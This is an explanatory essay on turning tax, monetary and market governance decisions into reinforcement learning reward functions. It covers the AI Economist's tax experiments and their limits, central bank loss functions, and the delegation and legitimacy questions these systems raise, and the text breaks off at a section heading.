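# Reducing institutional and market governance decisions to reward functions for reinforcement learning

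## What does it mean to turn a governance decision into a reward function?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a number that scores what followed, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total score. Since about 2020, researchers have applied RL to decisions that governments, central banks and market operators normally make about tax rates, interest rates, tariffs, market rules, and the settings of financial protocols (lending or trading systems that run as code). The learning system is the planner, because it sets the rules under which others act. It nearly always learns in a simulator, an artificial economy or market whose participants are also programs.

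Before any learning starts, someone has to write a reward function, the rule that turns what happens at each step into one number. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues wrote in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) that this task "often amounts to a decision of public policy". That seems right, but the designer also has to make half a dozen other choices, and some of them matter as much politically even though they look like engineering decisions.

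### A tax decision as a learning problem

Suppose a government revises its income tax once a year. RL requires this decision in a fixed form, usually a Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function, a discount factor and a starting point. A finance ministry has none of these ready, so somebody has to supply each one.

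The state describes the economy in enough detail that, given the current state and the planner's action, knowing the past would not improve a forecast of what comes next. In the tax case, it might include every household's income, savings and skill, plus the public debt. The designer decides what to include, and anything left out cannot affect the simulation. If the state has no variable for people's trust in the tax office, no simulated tax schedule can damage that trust, however harsh it is.

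The planner usually observes only part of the state. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), four simulated workers build houses, and the planner that taxes them cannot see how skilled each one is. Real tax authorities have the same problem, since they see what people earn but not what they could earn. A designer could let the planner observe more, but Gilbert and colleagues point out that deciding whether people's behaviour counts as an observation is also a decision about privacy and manipulation.

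The actions are the policy instruments the agent can adjust. In *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026), the simulated government controls taxes on consumption, income and assets, together with a spending ratio. A planner that controls only income-tax brackets can at most find the best brackets, even if a land tax would have done better.

The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In the tax case, it has to specify how much less people earn when the tax on earnings rises, which is an old empirical question. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, note that optimal tax rates run from roughly 20 to 80 per cent depending on the assumed response. A designer who assumes a particular response has therefore determined much of the answer before training begins.

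The designer must then choose a reward. In the multi-group tax game, the government's reward is production multiplied by an inverse Gini index. The Gini index measures inequality, so its inverse rises with equality. Economics doesn't require this formula. Multiplying the two quantities determines how much production the government will give up for a little more equality, and a designer who squared one of them would get a different tax system.

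Rewards arrive year after year, so the designer must also decide how much later ones count. The standard method is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … A benefit ten years away keeps 90 per cent of its weight if γ is 0.99 a year, but 35 per cent if γ is 0.90. That difference alone can reverse the ranking of a school-building programme and a tax rebate. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, found that researchers who apply RL to whole economies have hardly examined how far their results depend on γ. Some researchers omit discounting, as in *LLM Economist* (2025), a simulation whose workers are language models and whose planner maximises undiscounted welfare.

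Finally, the horizon is how far into the future the score counts outcomes. Gilbert and colleagues use a self-driving car to show the problems with setting it badly. The car may learn to slam on its brakes just before a stop sign if the horizon is too short, or to crawl along in preparation for congestion miles away if it is too long. Similarly, if a tax planner's score covers only four simulated years, it doesn't penalize a schedule that empties the treasury in the fifth.

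Training on all this produces a learned policy, which maps observations to actions. An official enters this year's figures, and the policy returns this year's rates.

### The planner moves first

Game theorists model taxes and taxpayers' responses to them as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move, followers observe it and choose their best reply, and the leader's payoff depends on both. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, build a general framework for AI-based policy-making on this structure. Their planner picks the rules of an economy, the participants pursue their own interests under those rules for many steps, and the planner's score depends on the outcome.

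A toy economy shows why the order of moves matters. Suppose two workers face a flat tax rate t. The first earns 1 unit per hour and the second earns 3. Each worker's utility is after-tax income minus h²/2, where h is the number of hours worked. Each does best by working (1 − t) × wage hours, so with no tax they earn 1 + 9 = 10 units in total. Tax revenue is 10t(1 − t), which peaks at 2.5 when the rate is 50 per cent and falls to zero at 100 per cent, when nobody works. A planner that treated the untaxed earnings as fixed would wrongly expect a 100 per cent tax to raise 10. In a Stackelberg game, the planner is scored after the workers respond, so it learns from the revenue each tax rate actually raises.

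Moving first can also be an advantage. Garrido-Merchán gives a small game in which the leader's first action pays 2 or 4, depending on the follower, and its second pays 1 or 3. The first action pays more whatever the follower does, so the leader chooses it when both move at the same time. The follower's best response then leaves the leader with 2. If the leader instead publicly commits to choosing each action with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between its own options. If the follower then breaks the tie in the leader's favour, as the standard definition assumes, the leader averages 3.5. This gain depends on the follower observing the commitment, so a government would lose it if nobody could read its tax rule.

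Training uses two nested loops. Simulated people learn to do well under the current tax schedule, and the planner then adjusts the schedule based on what they did. In this two-level learning, the planner and the people adapt to each other at the same time. The AI Economist, a well-known learned tax planner, works this way. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that when both sides learn at about the same speed, the schedule fits people's earlier behavior and training can become unstable, so two-level learning has to manage this problem. Rawat distinguishes two-level learning from a simpler variant in which only the planner learns and the rest of the economy follows fixed equations.

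### Adding people up

A reward function for a government normally contains a social welfare function, a formula that ranks states of a society by combining the situations of its members into one number. The inputs are usually utilities, which are numbers for how well off each person is. Zhang and colleagues give three standard examples. The utilitarian function is the sum of everyone's utility. The egalitarian function is the utility of the worst-off person. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities (and takes a root, which leaves the ranking unchanged), so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little.

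The example of the two workers can show how much the best tax rate depends on the choice of objective. Suppose the government splits the tax revenue equally between them, each worker treats that payment as fixed, and utility is money received minus the disutility of working. The best tax rate under each objective can then be calculated with algebra.

| What the planner maximises | Best tax rate | Utility of lower earner | Utility of higher earner | Sum |
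|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 0% | 0.50 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Product of utilities | 27% | 1.25 | 3.39 | 4.64 |
| Minimum utility | 44% | 1.39 | 2.62 | 4.01 |
| Tax revenue | 50% | 1.38 | 2.38 | 3.75 |

The economy, the workers and the available lever are the same in every row. The objective in the last row is not a welfare function, and it leaves both workers worse off than the one above it, which shows the risk of choosing an objective because it is easy to measure.

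The first row shows zero because the example counts a unit of money as equally valuable to both workers, so moving money between them adds nothing to the sum, while the tax discourages work. This does not mean that utilitarians oppose taxation. If an extra unit meant less to the richer worker, maximising the sum would also require some redistribution. *LLM Economist* gets a similar effect by dividing each worker's utility by that worker's income before adding up, which gives low earners more weight. Much of the political judgement can therefore lie in how utility is defined or weighted, rather than in the choice between sum, product and minimum.

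### From proofs to search

Long before RL was applied to the problem, economists working on optimal tax theory studied which taxes maximise a given social welfare function while distorting people's choices as little as possible. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the theory's closed-form solutions rely on very simple economies, with one or two rounds of taxation and strong assumptions about how incomes respond. RL appeals to researchers in this area largely because a simulator can represent a more complex economy than an equation solved by hand.

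The other ancestor is mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. One of Garrido-Merchán's examples is a choice between two roads. Without a toll, all the drivers take the road that can jam, and the total travel cost is 1. With a toll equal to the congestion each driver causes, half of them take the other road, and the cost falls to 0.75. The whole approach is attractive because good rules can make people better off while leaving the choices to them, and its critics should keep that in mind.

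For decades economists found such rules by intuition and proof. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed letting a computer search for them. The human designer specifies the possible outcomes, the preferences that people might have and how likely each is, and an objective such as total utility, minimum utility or revenue. A solver then finds the best rule for that setting. In *Automated Mechanism Design* (2003), Sandholm argued that this can beat the general-purpose rules in textbooks, which ignore what the designer knows about the people involved, and that it shifts the work of design from humans to a machine.

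A small example of Sandholm's shows that people still have to choose the objective. A divorcing couple owns a painting, and each spouse is either mildly fond of it (probability 0.8) or strongly attached to it (0.2). Having it is worth 2 to a fond spouse and 100 to an attached one. Joint ownership is worth half as much, and burning the painting lowers each spouse's utility by 10. The objective is the sum of their utilities. Sandholm first required a rule without payments or lotteries under which each spouse does best by being honest, whatever the other reports. The solver's rule gave the painting to the husband every time. Sandholm explained that the solver did not look for a fairer rule "because fairness is not part of the objective we specified".

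He then relaxed the requirement, so that honesty had to be each spouse's best choice only on average and only if the other spouse was honest. Under the new rule, the couple shares the painting if both report mild fondness, and a strongly attached spouse gets it if the other is only fond. If both report strong attachment, the arbitrator burns it. This deters bluffing, since a fond spouse who feigns attachment runs a one-in-five risk of the painting being burned. Expected total utility is about 32.5, against 21.6 for always favouring the husband, so the new rule is an improvement by the objective as written, even though it sometimes destroys the painting.

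Sandholm's solver returned a provably optimal rule for the problem it was given. RL handles richer settings, with many rounds and people who learn, but it doesn't guarantee an optimal rule. Rawat observes that when researchers in this field report that training has converged, they generally mean that the learned policy has stopped changing. According to *automated mechanism design*, a chapter from a course at Duke University, a few researchers before Conitzer and Sandholm had used computers only to tune a parameter of an existing mechanism. Much RL work on governance is similarly narrow, keeping the tax system as it is and adjusting the numbers inside it.

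### How much to hand over

How a planner works does not determine how much authority it has. At the lowest level of delegation, the system advises by proposing a tax schedule or simulating the effects of a minister's schedule, and officials decide. Zhang and colleagues mean this when they write about assisting policymakers.

At the next degree, the system sets values itself, within limits that people have approved. The same authors' framework formalizes such a limit by letting the planner choose any rules whose distance from a starting set of rules stays below a fixed bound. This bound is a constraint, so the system may not exceed it however much reward it would gain. How much protection it gives depends on whether the starting point can move. If the starting point is fixed, an allowance of two percentage points keeps a tax rate within two points of its original value permanently. If the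 starting point is reset each year to the rate last chosen, the tax rate can move by up to twenty points in ten years.

At the highest degree, the system sets the values, and no person approves the figure or the range. The software does not determine which degree applies, because an official can read a learned policy's output and ignore it, or a contractor can connect the same policy to the payroll system.

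Planners in the research literature mostly set rules directly, but for simulated people. In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues described the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. They added that practitioners consider AI-designed mechanisms unready for the real world, above all when they affect public health or the redistribution of wealth.

Procedural legitimacy also matters once real people live under such rules. It is the standing a rule has because of who made it and how, rather than how well it works. A parliament can give a tax rate this standing by debating and passing it, even if most economists think the rate is wrong. A well-chosen rate can lack it if a contractor slipped the rate into the payroll software.

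Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to find out about a rule, challenge it and have it changed. A formal right of appeal is of little use to a taxpayer who cannot learn what rule produced the bill.

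## How did an AI planner learn to set taxes, and what did it achieve?

Zheng, Trott and colleagues, at Harvard University and the software company Salesforce, published three versions of *The AI Economist*, which describes the planner that most later work on learned taxation starts from. The 2020 version reported that the planner beat a standard formula from tax theory by 16 per cent on the researchers' chosen objective. The 2021 version reworked the experiments and listed the training settings. The final version, published in *Science Advances* in 2022, put the gain at roughly 2 to 12 per cent, depending on the objective and the number of workers. All the taxpayers were programs, except in a small 2020 trial with paid human players.

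### Wood, stone and houses

The main simulator, Gather-Trade-Build, is a square grid with water that workers cannot cross. It holds either four workers on 25 by 25 cells or ten workers on 40 by 40. Wood and stone appear at random on certain cells, and workers collect them by walking there. A worker can build a house from one unit of each and receives 10 to 30 coins for it, depending on the worker's fixed building skill. These coins represent payments from a wider economy that the simulator leaves out. Workers can also buy and sell wood and stone among themselves by posting bids and offers of up to 10 coins a unit in a common market.

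Everything a worker does costs labour. In the settings that Zheng and colleagues listed in 2021, moving one cell or picking something up costs 0.21 units, a trade costs 0.05 and a house costs 2.1. A worker's utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the number of coins the worker holds, L is all the labour so far, and η (set to 0.23) controls how quickly extra coins lose their value. One more coin adds about C^(−η) to utility, so a worker with 1,000 coins values it 41 per cent less than a worker with 100 does. At some point another house is no longer worth the effort. Skilled workers reach that point later, because each house pays them more for the same labour.

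The workers learn to specialise without being assigned jobs. Those with low building skill gather and sell wood and stone, while the most skilled worker buys materials and builds. The team regards this as a sign that the simulator behaves like an economy. This is a reasonable but modest check, since the designers had already given the workers unequal skills and a market.

### What the planner controls and observes

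Each run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Each rate applies only to the income within its bracket. The team took the fixed bracket cut-offs from the US federal income tax, with one coin for every $1,000, so they fall at about 10, 39, 84, 161, 204 and 510 coins. Each rate is a multiple of 5 from 0 to 100 per cent, which gives 21 choices per bracket and about 1.8 billion possible schedules.

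At the end of the year the workers pay their taxes, and the simulator divides all the revenue equally among them. Anyone who paid less than the average therefore gets back more than they paid.

The planner observes each worker's coins, wood, stone and previous year's earnings, along with the market's prices and open orders. It cannot observe skill or labour. In the 2020 version it also observed the whole map, but Zheng and colleagues later removed the map from its inputs because pilot runs went equally well without it. The planner has to apply one tax schedule to everybody, even though it observes individual earnings.

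### The two objectives

The team trained separate planners for two social welfare functions. The first is a weighted sum of utilities,

welfare = Σ ωᵢuᵢ, with each ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ

and with weights that add up to 1. A worker who holds 100 coins counts ten times as much as one who holds 1,000. The 2022 article calls this objective utilitarian, whereas the 2020 preprint kept that word for a sum with equal weights.

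The second objective is equality times productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where G is the Gini index and N is the number of workers. Equality is 1 when everyone holds the same amount and 0 when one worker holds everything.

With four workers, the second formula multiplies out to 2 times the poorest worker's coins, plus 4/3 times the next poorest's, plus 2/3 times the third's, plus nothing for the richest. An extra coin for the richest worker raises productivity but lowers equality by exactly enough to cancel the gain. The richest worker therefore affects the score only by paying tax and buying from the others. The formula leaves out labour, so the score is the same even if the workers exhaust themselves to earn the same coins.

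In both cases the planner's reward at each step is the change in welfare since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes would add up to the final level of welfare. The team used a discount factor of 0.998 per step, so a reward 500 steps away has 37 per cent of its full weight. They chose a value below 1 for practical reasons and did not otherwise tune it.

Calculating the first objective also requires knowing how much each worker labours. The planner cannot observe this, but the simulator records it exactly, so the score used in training can include it. A real tax authority has no such record and would have to replace this objective with something it could measure.

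### Keeping both sides learning

Neural networks control the workers and the planner. The team trained them with proximal policy optimisation, a common RL method that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that scored better than expected, while limiting how much it can change in each update. The workers share a single network but behave differently because the network takes each worker's own skill, possessions and surroundings as input.

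Without intervention, this kind of training easily collapses. An untrained worker acts at random, and since most actions require labour and few earn coins, its utility falls and it may learn to do nothing. An untrained planner makes this more likely because its random taxes can take most of what the worker earns. Once nobody works, the planner scores poorly whatever rates it sets, so its scores can't help it improve them. Training also suffers from the usual instability of two-level learning, which persists even after both the workers and the planner become competent.

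The remedy was curriculum learning, which makes the problem harder in stages. The workers first trained for 50 million steps without tax, while the penalty for labour rose gradually to its full level. Taxes then began, and the ceiling on marginal rates rose from 10 to 100 per cent over 27 million steps.

The team also controlled how randomly the planner acted. Entropy, −E[log π(a|o)], measures how spread out a policy's choices are, where π(a|o) is the probability of action a given observation o. It is zero if the planner always picks the same rates, and highest if it picks every rate equally often. Adding an entropy bonus to the planner's objective kept its early taxes close to random, so the workers met many different schedules and learned to respond to each. The team then reduced the bonus, and after about 30 million steps the planner's choices became less random and its score started to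 rise. When the team reduced the bonus too quickly, the planner did not improve. This second phase lasted a billion steps.

Other researchers have met the same difficulty. Rawat describes a 2022 model by Curry and colleagues, with 100 workers, ten firms and a government, in which the participants learned nothing of interest until the team trained consumers, firms and government in stages. *LLM Economist* instead uses a tax year of 128 steps, which gave workers enough time to adjust to a new tax schedule. Shorter years interrupted the adjustment, and longer ones brought no measurable benefit.

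### A test with a known answer

Before trusting the planner in a world that nobody can solve by hand, the team tried it in one where theory supplies the best tax. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a widely used formula in 2001 for the optimal marginal rate at income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e(z))

G(z) is the average weight that the social welfare function gives to people who earn more than z, on a scale where the average over everyone is 1. It is not the Gini index. a(z) describes how quickly incomes thin out above z. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. If people respond strongly, e is high and the best rate is low. For example, with G = 0.4 and a = 2, the formula gives a rate of 26 per cent when e is 0.87 and 9 per cent when e is 3.

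The test economy had 100 workers who each chose their hours once, after the planner had set the tax. They did not trade, so no worker's choice affected anyone else's earnings. The disutility of work rose with hours to the power 3.5, which implies an elasticity of 0.4 for every worker. These conditions suit the formula perfectly. The AI Economist arrived at nearly the same schedule as the formula, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant, so two-level learning can find the right answer when one is known. Both did much better than no tax or a version of the US schedule.

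### How large were the gains?

In Gather-Trade-Build, the team compared the planner with three baselines. The first had no taxes, and the second used the 2018 US federal rates, which rise from 10 to 37 per cent. The third applied the Saez formula, recalculated from the incomes workers had recently reported.

They used six versions of the world. Two had an open map whose four quarters are connected, with four or ten workers. The other four had ten workers on a map that water divides completely, so that only some workers could reach both wood and stone. These are the gains over the Saez tax on the open map:

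| Number of workers | Utility weighted by inverse income | Equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 8% | about 12% |
| 10 | about 2% | 8.6% |

Zheng and colleagues report that the planner scored highest throughout. Its advantage over each baseline was statistically significant with one exception. On the divided map where the two middle-skilled workers had access to both materials, it did not significantly beat the US schedule on equality times productivity.

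The exception is less surprising given that, with ten workers, the US schedule often did better than the Saez tax on that objective, even though nobody designed it for the simulated economy. A percentage gain over Saez can therefore overstate the gain over the best available alternative. The fall from 8 to 2 per cent on the other objective matters because a real tax system covers millions of people. Two population sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect the advantage to grow.

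### The trouble with elasticity

The Saez formula requires a value for the elasticity. The team first estimated it much as an economist would. They trained workers under a range of flat taxes, recorded total income under each, and fitted a line to the logarithm of income against the logarithm of the share that workers kept. The slope gave an elasticity of about 0.87.

They then put a range of elasticities into the formula, trained workers under each resulting tax, and compared the welfare scores. A value of about 3, more than three times the estimate from the data, worked best on both objectives. The comparisons in the 2022 article use the best-performing value for each world.

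The team found the value of 3 by running the whole simulated economy repeatedly under different taxes, which no government can do with a real one. This makes the baseline stronger than any an economist could have built from the income data alone. In 2020 the team had used an elasticity estimated from data, and the gain was 16 per cent. With the tuned baseline, the gain was about 12 per cent on the same objective, again with four workers. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the better baseline may not account for the whole drop.

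The gap between 0.87 and 3 arises largely because the workers trade. In the four-worker world, only the most skilled builder earns enough to pay the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rises, the builder buys less wood and stone. Prices and sales fall, and the two least skilled workers lose income even though they don't pay that rate. Saez's formula leaves out this effect because he assumed that each person responds to taxes independently. An elasticity of 3 is probably best understood as a correction for this omission. It lowers tax rates, which happens to protect the gatherers' sales, but it doesn't measure how sensitive any worker is to tax.

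The team concludes that the Saez tax is suboptimal in a dynamic economy with interactions. That is fair for the simulated economy, but it doesn't show that AI outperforms economics in general, because the comparison favoured the planner. The Saez formula had one number tuned to the simulator, while the planner used a neural network trained for a billion steps and could change seven tax rates every year in response to what it observed.

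The 2022 article does not compare the AI planner with an ordinary computer search for the best seven fixed rates. That comparison would show how much of the gain needs RL. Some evidence comes from a larger tax simulator that Mi and colleagues built in 2024. According to Rawat, all seven RL methods they tested did better than a genetic algorithm, which searches by mutating and selecting candidate solutions.

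### A tax that goes up, down and up again

Most income taxes are progressive, meaning that marginal rates rise with income. The Saez tax in this simulator was regressive, with lower rates on higher incomes, because the designers had capped the workers' skills, which made very high incomes scarce. With four workers on the open map, the AI Economist set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and above, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510, so its schedule was neither progressive nor regressive.

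Under this schedule, the most skilled worker transferred 46 per cent more wealth to the others than under the baselines, and the low-skilled workers earned 9 per cent more from trading. Incomes in the top bracket became rare, and far more incomes fell into the lightly taxed bracket below it. The 2020 planner had followed a similar pattern, with a high rate at the top. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent.

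The planner learned different tax schedules in different simulated worlds. The two objectives led to similar taxes with four workers but different taxes with ten, where rates were lower overall for equality times productivity. On the divided map, the schedule for equality times productivity depended on where workers lived. The rate on income from 204 to 510 coins was lower than the rates on income below 84 coins if the two most skilled workers had access to both materials, and higher if they did not.

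These differences were not random, since the planner reliably learned similar schedules when training was repeated in the same world with the same objective. The median distance between those schedules was 0.15, compared with 0.57 between schedules for different worlds or objectives.

Zheng and colleagues write that the complexity of these worlds makes an intuitive explanation of the schedules impossible. They take the variation in the schedules as evidence that the method adapts to its circumstances. It is also evidence that the best schedule depends on details a government might get wrong, such as who lives near which resource. The first reading is more interesting to a researcher exploring tax theory, but the second is more pressing for a finance minister who must defend a higher rate on an income of 100 coins than on one of 200. The team acknowledges that simpler taxes would be easier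 to explain but seem to score worse.

### How the workers gamed it

High earners learned to exploit the dip in the rates by alternating between years of high and low income. A builder can do this by stocking up on materials in one year and building in the next.

An invented example shows how bunching income into one year can reduce a worker's tax. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent up to 40 coins, 50 per cent from 40 to 160, and 10 per cent above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 64 coins a year, or 128 in total. One who earns 320 in the first year and nothing in the second passes through the 50 per cent bracket only once and pays 80. Under the US rates, bunching would raise the total from about 65 coins to 87, because it pushes more income into higher brackets. The team found bunching under the Saez tax and the AI Economist, but not under the US schedule.

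Zheng and colleagues call this behaviour tax gaming and distinguish it from tax evasion, because the workers report everything they earn and only choose when to earn it. As gaming increased, the AI Economist lost more revenue and its advantage over the baselines shrank, but it still collected more than any of them.

The discovery may be more useful than the tax schedule. Nobody programmed the workers to look for loopholes, and the authors point out that deriving such strategies from theory would be too complex to be practical in a world like this. A government could use simulated taxpayers to look for weaknesses in a tax designed by people.

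### Critics and later users

Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?*, a commentary on the 2020 version from a US policy research institute, likewise finds the simulated taxpayers more promising than the planner. It notes that researchers had considered using RL to set policy in simulated economies as early as 2004, and that existing methods can already compare tax systems far more complicated than a list of marginal rates. But those methods handle behaviour badly. The large models that analysts use for US tax proposals calculate each household's bill from anonymised tax returns, then add limited adjustments for how people might respond. This works fairly well for small reforms, but for large ones the adjustments matter more and are much harder to check, so simulated taxpayers that learn their own responses could fill a gap.

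Brookings sees two obstacles. A realistic simulator would need markets for jobs, housing, education, finance and care, and would take an enormous amount of time to build. The simulated workers are also "preternaturally rational", pursuing money and leisure as no human would. Human players in the 2020 trial often achieved lower utility than the simulated workers, even though the screen showed them how many more houses would be profitable.

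The team partly answers the objection about rationality by arguing that it is a good assumption when the stakes are high and the decision recurs, as with income tax, and that it provides a benchmark in any case. This argument fits a wealthy taxpayer with an accountant better than a shop worker filling in a form alone. The team also claims to avoid the Lucas critique, the objection that past data cannot predict how people will respond to a new policy, because its simulated workers adapt to each tax. However, how they adapt depends on the simulator's rules and rewards.

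Rawat calls the results "suggestive rather than decisive". The planner found tax schedules that the Saez approach does not, but its ranking above the baselines depends on the chosen social welfare function and on the assumption that people can respond only with the actions available in the simulator. If workers could move abroad, for example, a schedule that takes more from the best builder might score very differently.

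Researchers outside the original team have also used the simulator. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* tested a planner of a different design in the four-worker world, with the same grid size and ten tax periods, but did not check the original percentages.

Studies using larger simulators have reported bigger gains. According to Rawat, Mi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a learned tax policy for 1,000 simulated households raised output per person to four times the level under the Saez tax and nineteen times the level under the 2022 US schedule. The simulator was calibrated to US data, but it is hard to believe that better tax brackets could raise American output nineteenfold, so the result suggests a problem in the simulator more than one in the tax code.

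### What the model leaves out

In Gather-Trade-Build, tax revenue goes back to the workers in cash. There are no schools, hospitals or roads to fund, so the planner never has to weigh a tax cut against a public service. Workers' skills are fixed, so education could not help them even if the revenue paid for it. Workers also cannot fall ill, grow old, support a family or leave the country.

They also have no politics. The planner faces no elections and keeps its position however the workers fare. The workers have no rights that would limit it, since it can always set a marginal rate of 100 per cent. Two members of the team, Stephan Zheng and David Parkes, later worked on the framework of Zhang and colleagues, which also lets the people under the planner vote on its objective.

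The simulation also leaves out tax evasion, which probably makes high tax rates look better than they would in a real economy, where people might respond by hiding income. The simulated workers can only work less or shift income between years.

The simulation is only loosely based on real data. The team adjusted skills, labour costs and the value of money until incomes under the US tax roughly matched the American distribution in 2018. Even with that match, the simulated workers may not respond to a different tax as Americans would, and the planner's choice of tax depends on that response.

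Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not endorse the planner's tax schedule for use in the real economy. In their 2022 article, they wrote that the results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". They called for more realistic simulators and for broad consultation across disciplines on how much realism would be enough.

In the ethics section of the 2022 article, Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future, larger version of their system to increase inequality and hide this behind the AI's results. Simulators that leave out some communities or kinds of worker could also produce biased recommendations. They ask that any policy built on such simulations use code that outsiders can inspect, and that users document the ethical considerations of their models. Two outside reviewers, a law professor and a project lead at the World Economic Forum, read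 the paper and judged it safe to publish.

The authors also hope that open code will make policymaking more democratic by letting people from many fields examine and debate the model. Critics could find flaws in the model, such as a missing hospital or an implausible labour cost. Open code would help them less in understanding the tax schedule, which the authors could not explain intuitively even with full access to everything that produced it.

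The planner in these experiments taxes everyone by the same schedule. In the 2020 and 2021 versions of the paper, Zheng and colleagues also warned that richer data could allow a system to set taxes person by person, and they expected "a strong need for robust debate" about that. They left this warning out of the journal article.

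## How are interest rates and tariffs learned, and whose goals do they serve?

Central banks look like an easier case for RL than tax authorities. The designer of a tax planner has to decide how much equality is worth, whereas a central bank already has a goal, usually low and stable inflation and sometimes high employment too. Legislators often let the bank choose the interest rate that serves this goal. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less. This slows inflation but also reduces output and employment.

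A goal stated in words is not yet a reward function, though, and much of the politics returns when someone converts it into one.

### From a mandate to a loss function

Economists usually express a central bank's goals as a quadratic loss:

loss = (π − π*)² + λy²

Here π is inflation and π* is its target. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which production exceeds or falls short of the level the economy can sustain. The weight λ sets how much output matters compared with inflation. The reward is the negative of the loss, so its highest possible value is zero.

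Squaring penalizes large misses disproportionately. One year with inflation two points off target adds 4 to the penalty, while two years at one point off add 2 in total. Squaring also treats misses above and below target alike, so with a target of 2 per cent, inflation of 1 per cent is penalized as much as inflation of 3 per cent.

Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, use a version meant to capture the US Federal Reserve's dual mandate on prices and employment:

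reward = −[(π − 2)² + 0.5(u − 4.5)² + 0.1(Δi)²]

where u is the unemployment rate and Δi is the change in the interest rate that quarter. If inflation is 4 per cent, unemployment is 5.5 per cent and the bank raises its rate by half a point, the reward is −(4 + 0.5 + 0.025) = −4.525.

The mandate doesn't specify these weights, and the paper calls its choice somewhat arbitrary. The formula also penalises unemployment of 3.5 per cent as much as 5.5 per cent, which people who found work in the tighter labour market might dispute. Penalising very low unemployment partly counts the same harm twice, because the usual reason for doing so is that it leads to inflation later, and the reward already penalises inflation when it arrives.

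### How the weight changes the rate

Suppose the interest rate is 3 per cent. If the bank leaves it there, inflation next year will be 4 per cent, against a target of 2, and output will be exactly at its sustainable level. Each point added to the rate lowers inflation by half a point and output by 1 per cent. After a rise of x points, the loss is (2 − 0.5x)² + λx², which is smallest when x = 2/(0.5 + 2λ).

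| Weight on output (λ) | Chosen interest rate | Inflation | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0 − 4.0% |
| 0.25 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0 − 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 3.3% | 0 − 1.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.6% | 0 − 0.8% |

The chosen rate varies by more than three points across the rows, even though the forecast and the inflation target are the same in each. Someone with an insecure job and a mortgage would probably prefer the bottom row, and a pensioner on a fixed income might prefer the top one. A real bank could spread the adjustment over several years, which would make the choice less stark but would not remove it.

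### What the learned rules achieved

The best-known study is Hinterlang and Tänzer's *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (2021). They first used quarterly US data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how inflation and output respond to the interest rate, once with linear equations and once with a neural network. They then trained an RL agent to set the rate in the estimated economy. According to Rawat, the best linear rule cut the central bank's loss by more than 35 per cent compared with common policy rules and with the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. Hinterlang and Tänzer report that a nonlinear rule, also a neural network, cut it by over 43 per cent.

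The common rules are based on one that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. It adds together a normal inflation-adjusted interest rate, current inflation, half of the amount by which inflation exceeds its target, and half of the output gap. If the normal rate and the inflation target are both 2 per cent, inflation is 4 per cent and the output gap is zero, the rule gives 2 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 7 per cent. Anyone can check that sum, an advantage that the 43 per cent figure does not measure.

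Wang and colleagues obtained a much smaller gain. They fitted linear equations to US data from 1955 to 2025 and compared nine RL methods over simulated periods of up to 20 years. Tabular Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest methods, had the best average score, −615, compared with −681 for a deep neural network and −683 for the Taylor rule. It divides the possible economic conditions into 1,512 cells and, for each cell, keeps a running estimate of the total future reward from raising the rate by half a point, lowering it by half a point or leaving it unchanged.

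That is a 10 per cent improvement on the Taylor rule, but scores varied widely between simulated periods, with standard deviations of 310 for Q-learning and 502 for the Taylor rule. Wang and colleagues calculate that the difference between Q-learning and the neural network is negligible relative to this spread. With only four variables and linear equations, the model gives a neural network little complexity to exploit, so these results do not show that central banks should use lookup tables.

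Never changing the rate scored −715, less than 5 per cent worse than the Taylor rule. The paper suggests that its simulated economy may reward stability. The penalty for changing the rate can't explain the result, since a half-point move adds only 0.025 to a typical quarterly loss of about 12. A likelier explanation is that the interest rate has little effect in the fitted equations. Central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often appear together in historical data. A simple regression can therefore understate how much higher rates reduce inflation, which makes a simulator built on it unreliable for comparing interest-rate policies.

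Khundadze and Semmler applied RL to the eurozone in 2025. As Rawat describes it, their model has a northern and a southern bloc that suffer different economic shocks, and the agent tries to stabilise inflation, output and debt. The agent matched or outperformed a conventional controller that recalculates its plan every period, and it coped better when a shock hit the blocs unequally. It learned, among other things, to transfer money between the blocs. This makes economic sense, since one interest rate cannot suit both a boom in the north and a slump in the south. But no single European institution holds all the powers the designers gave the agent. The central bank has no authority to order such transfers, and governments have argued about them for years.

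### Why beating the historical rate is weak evidence

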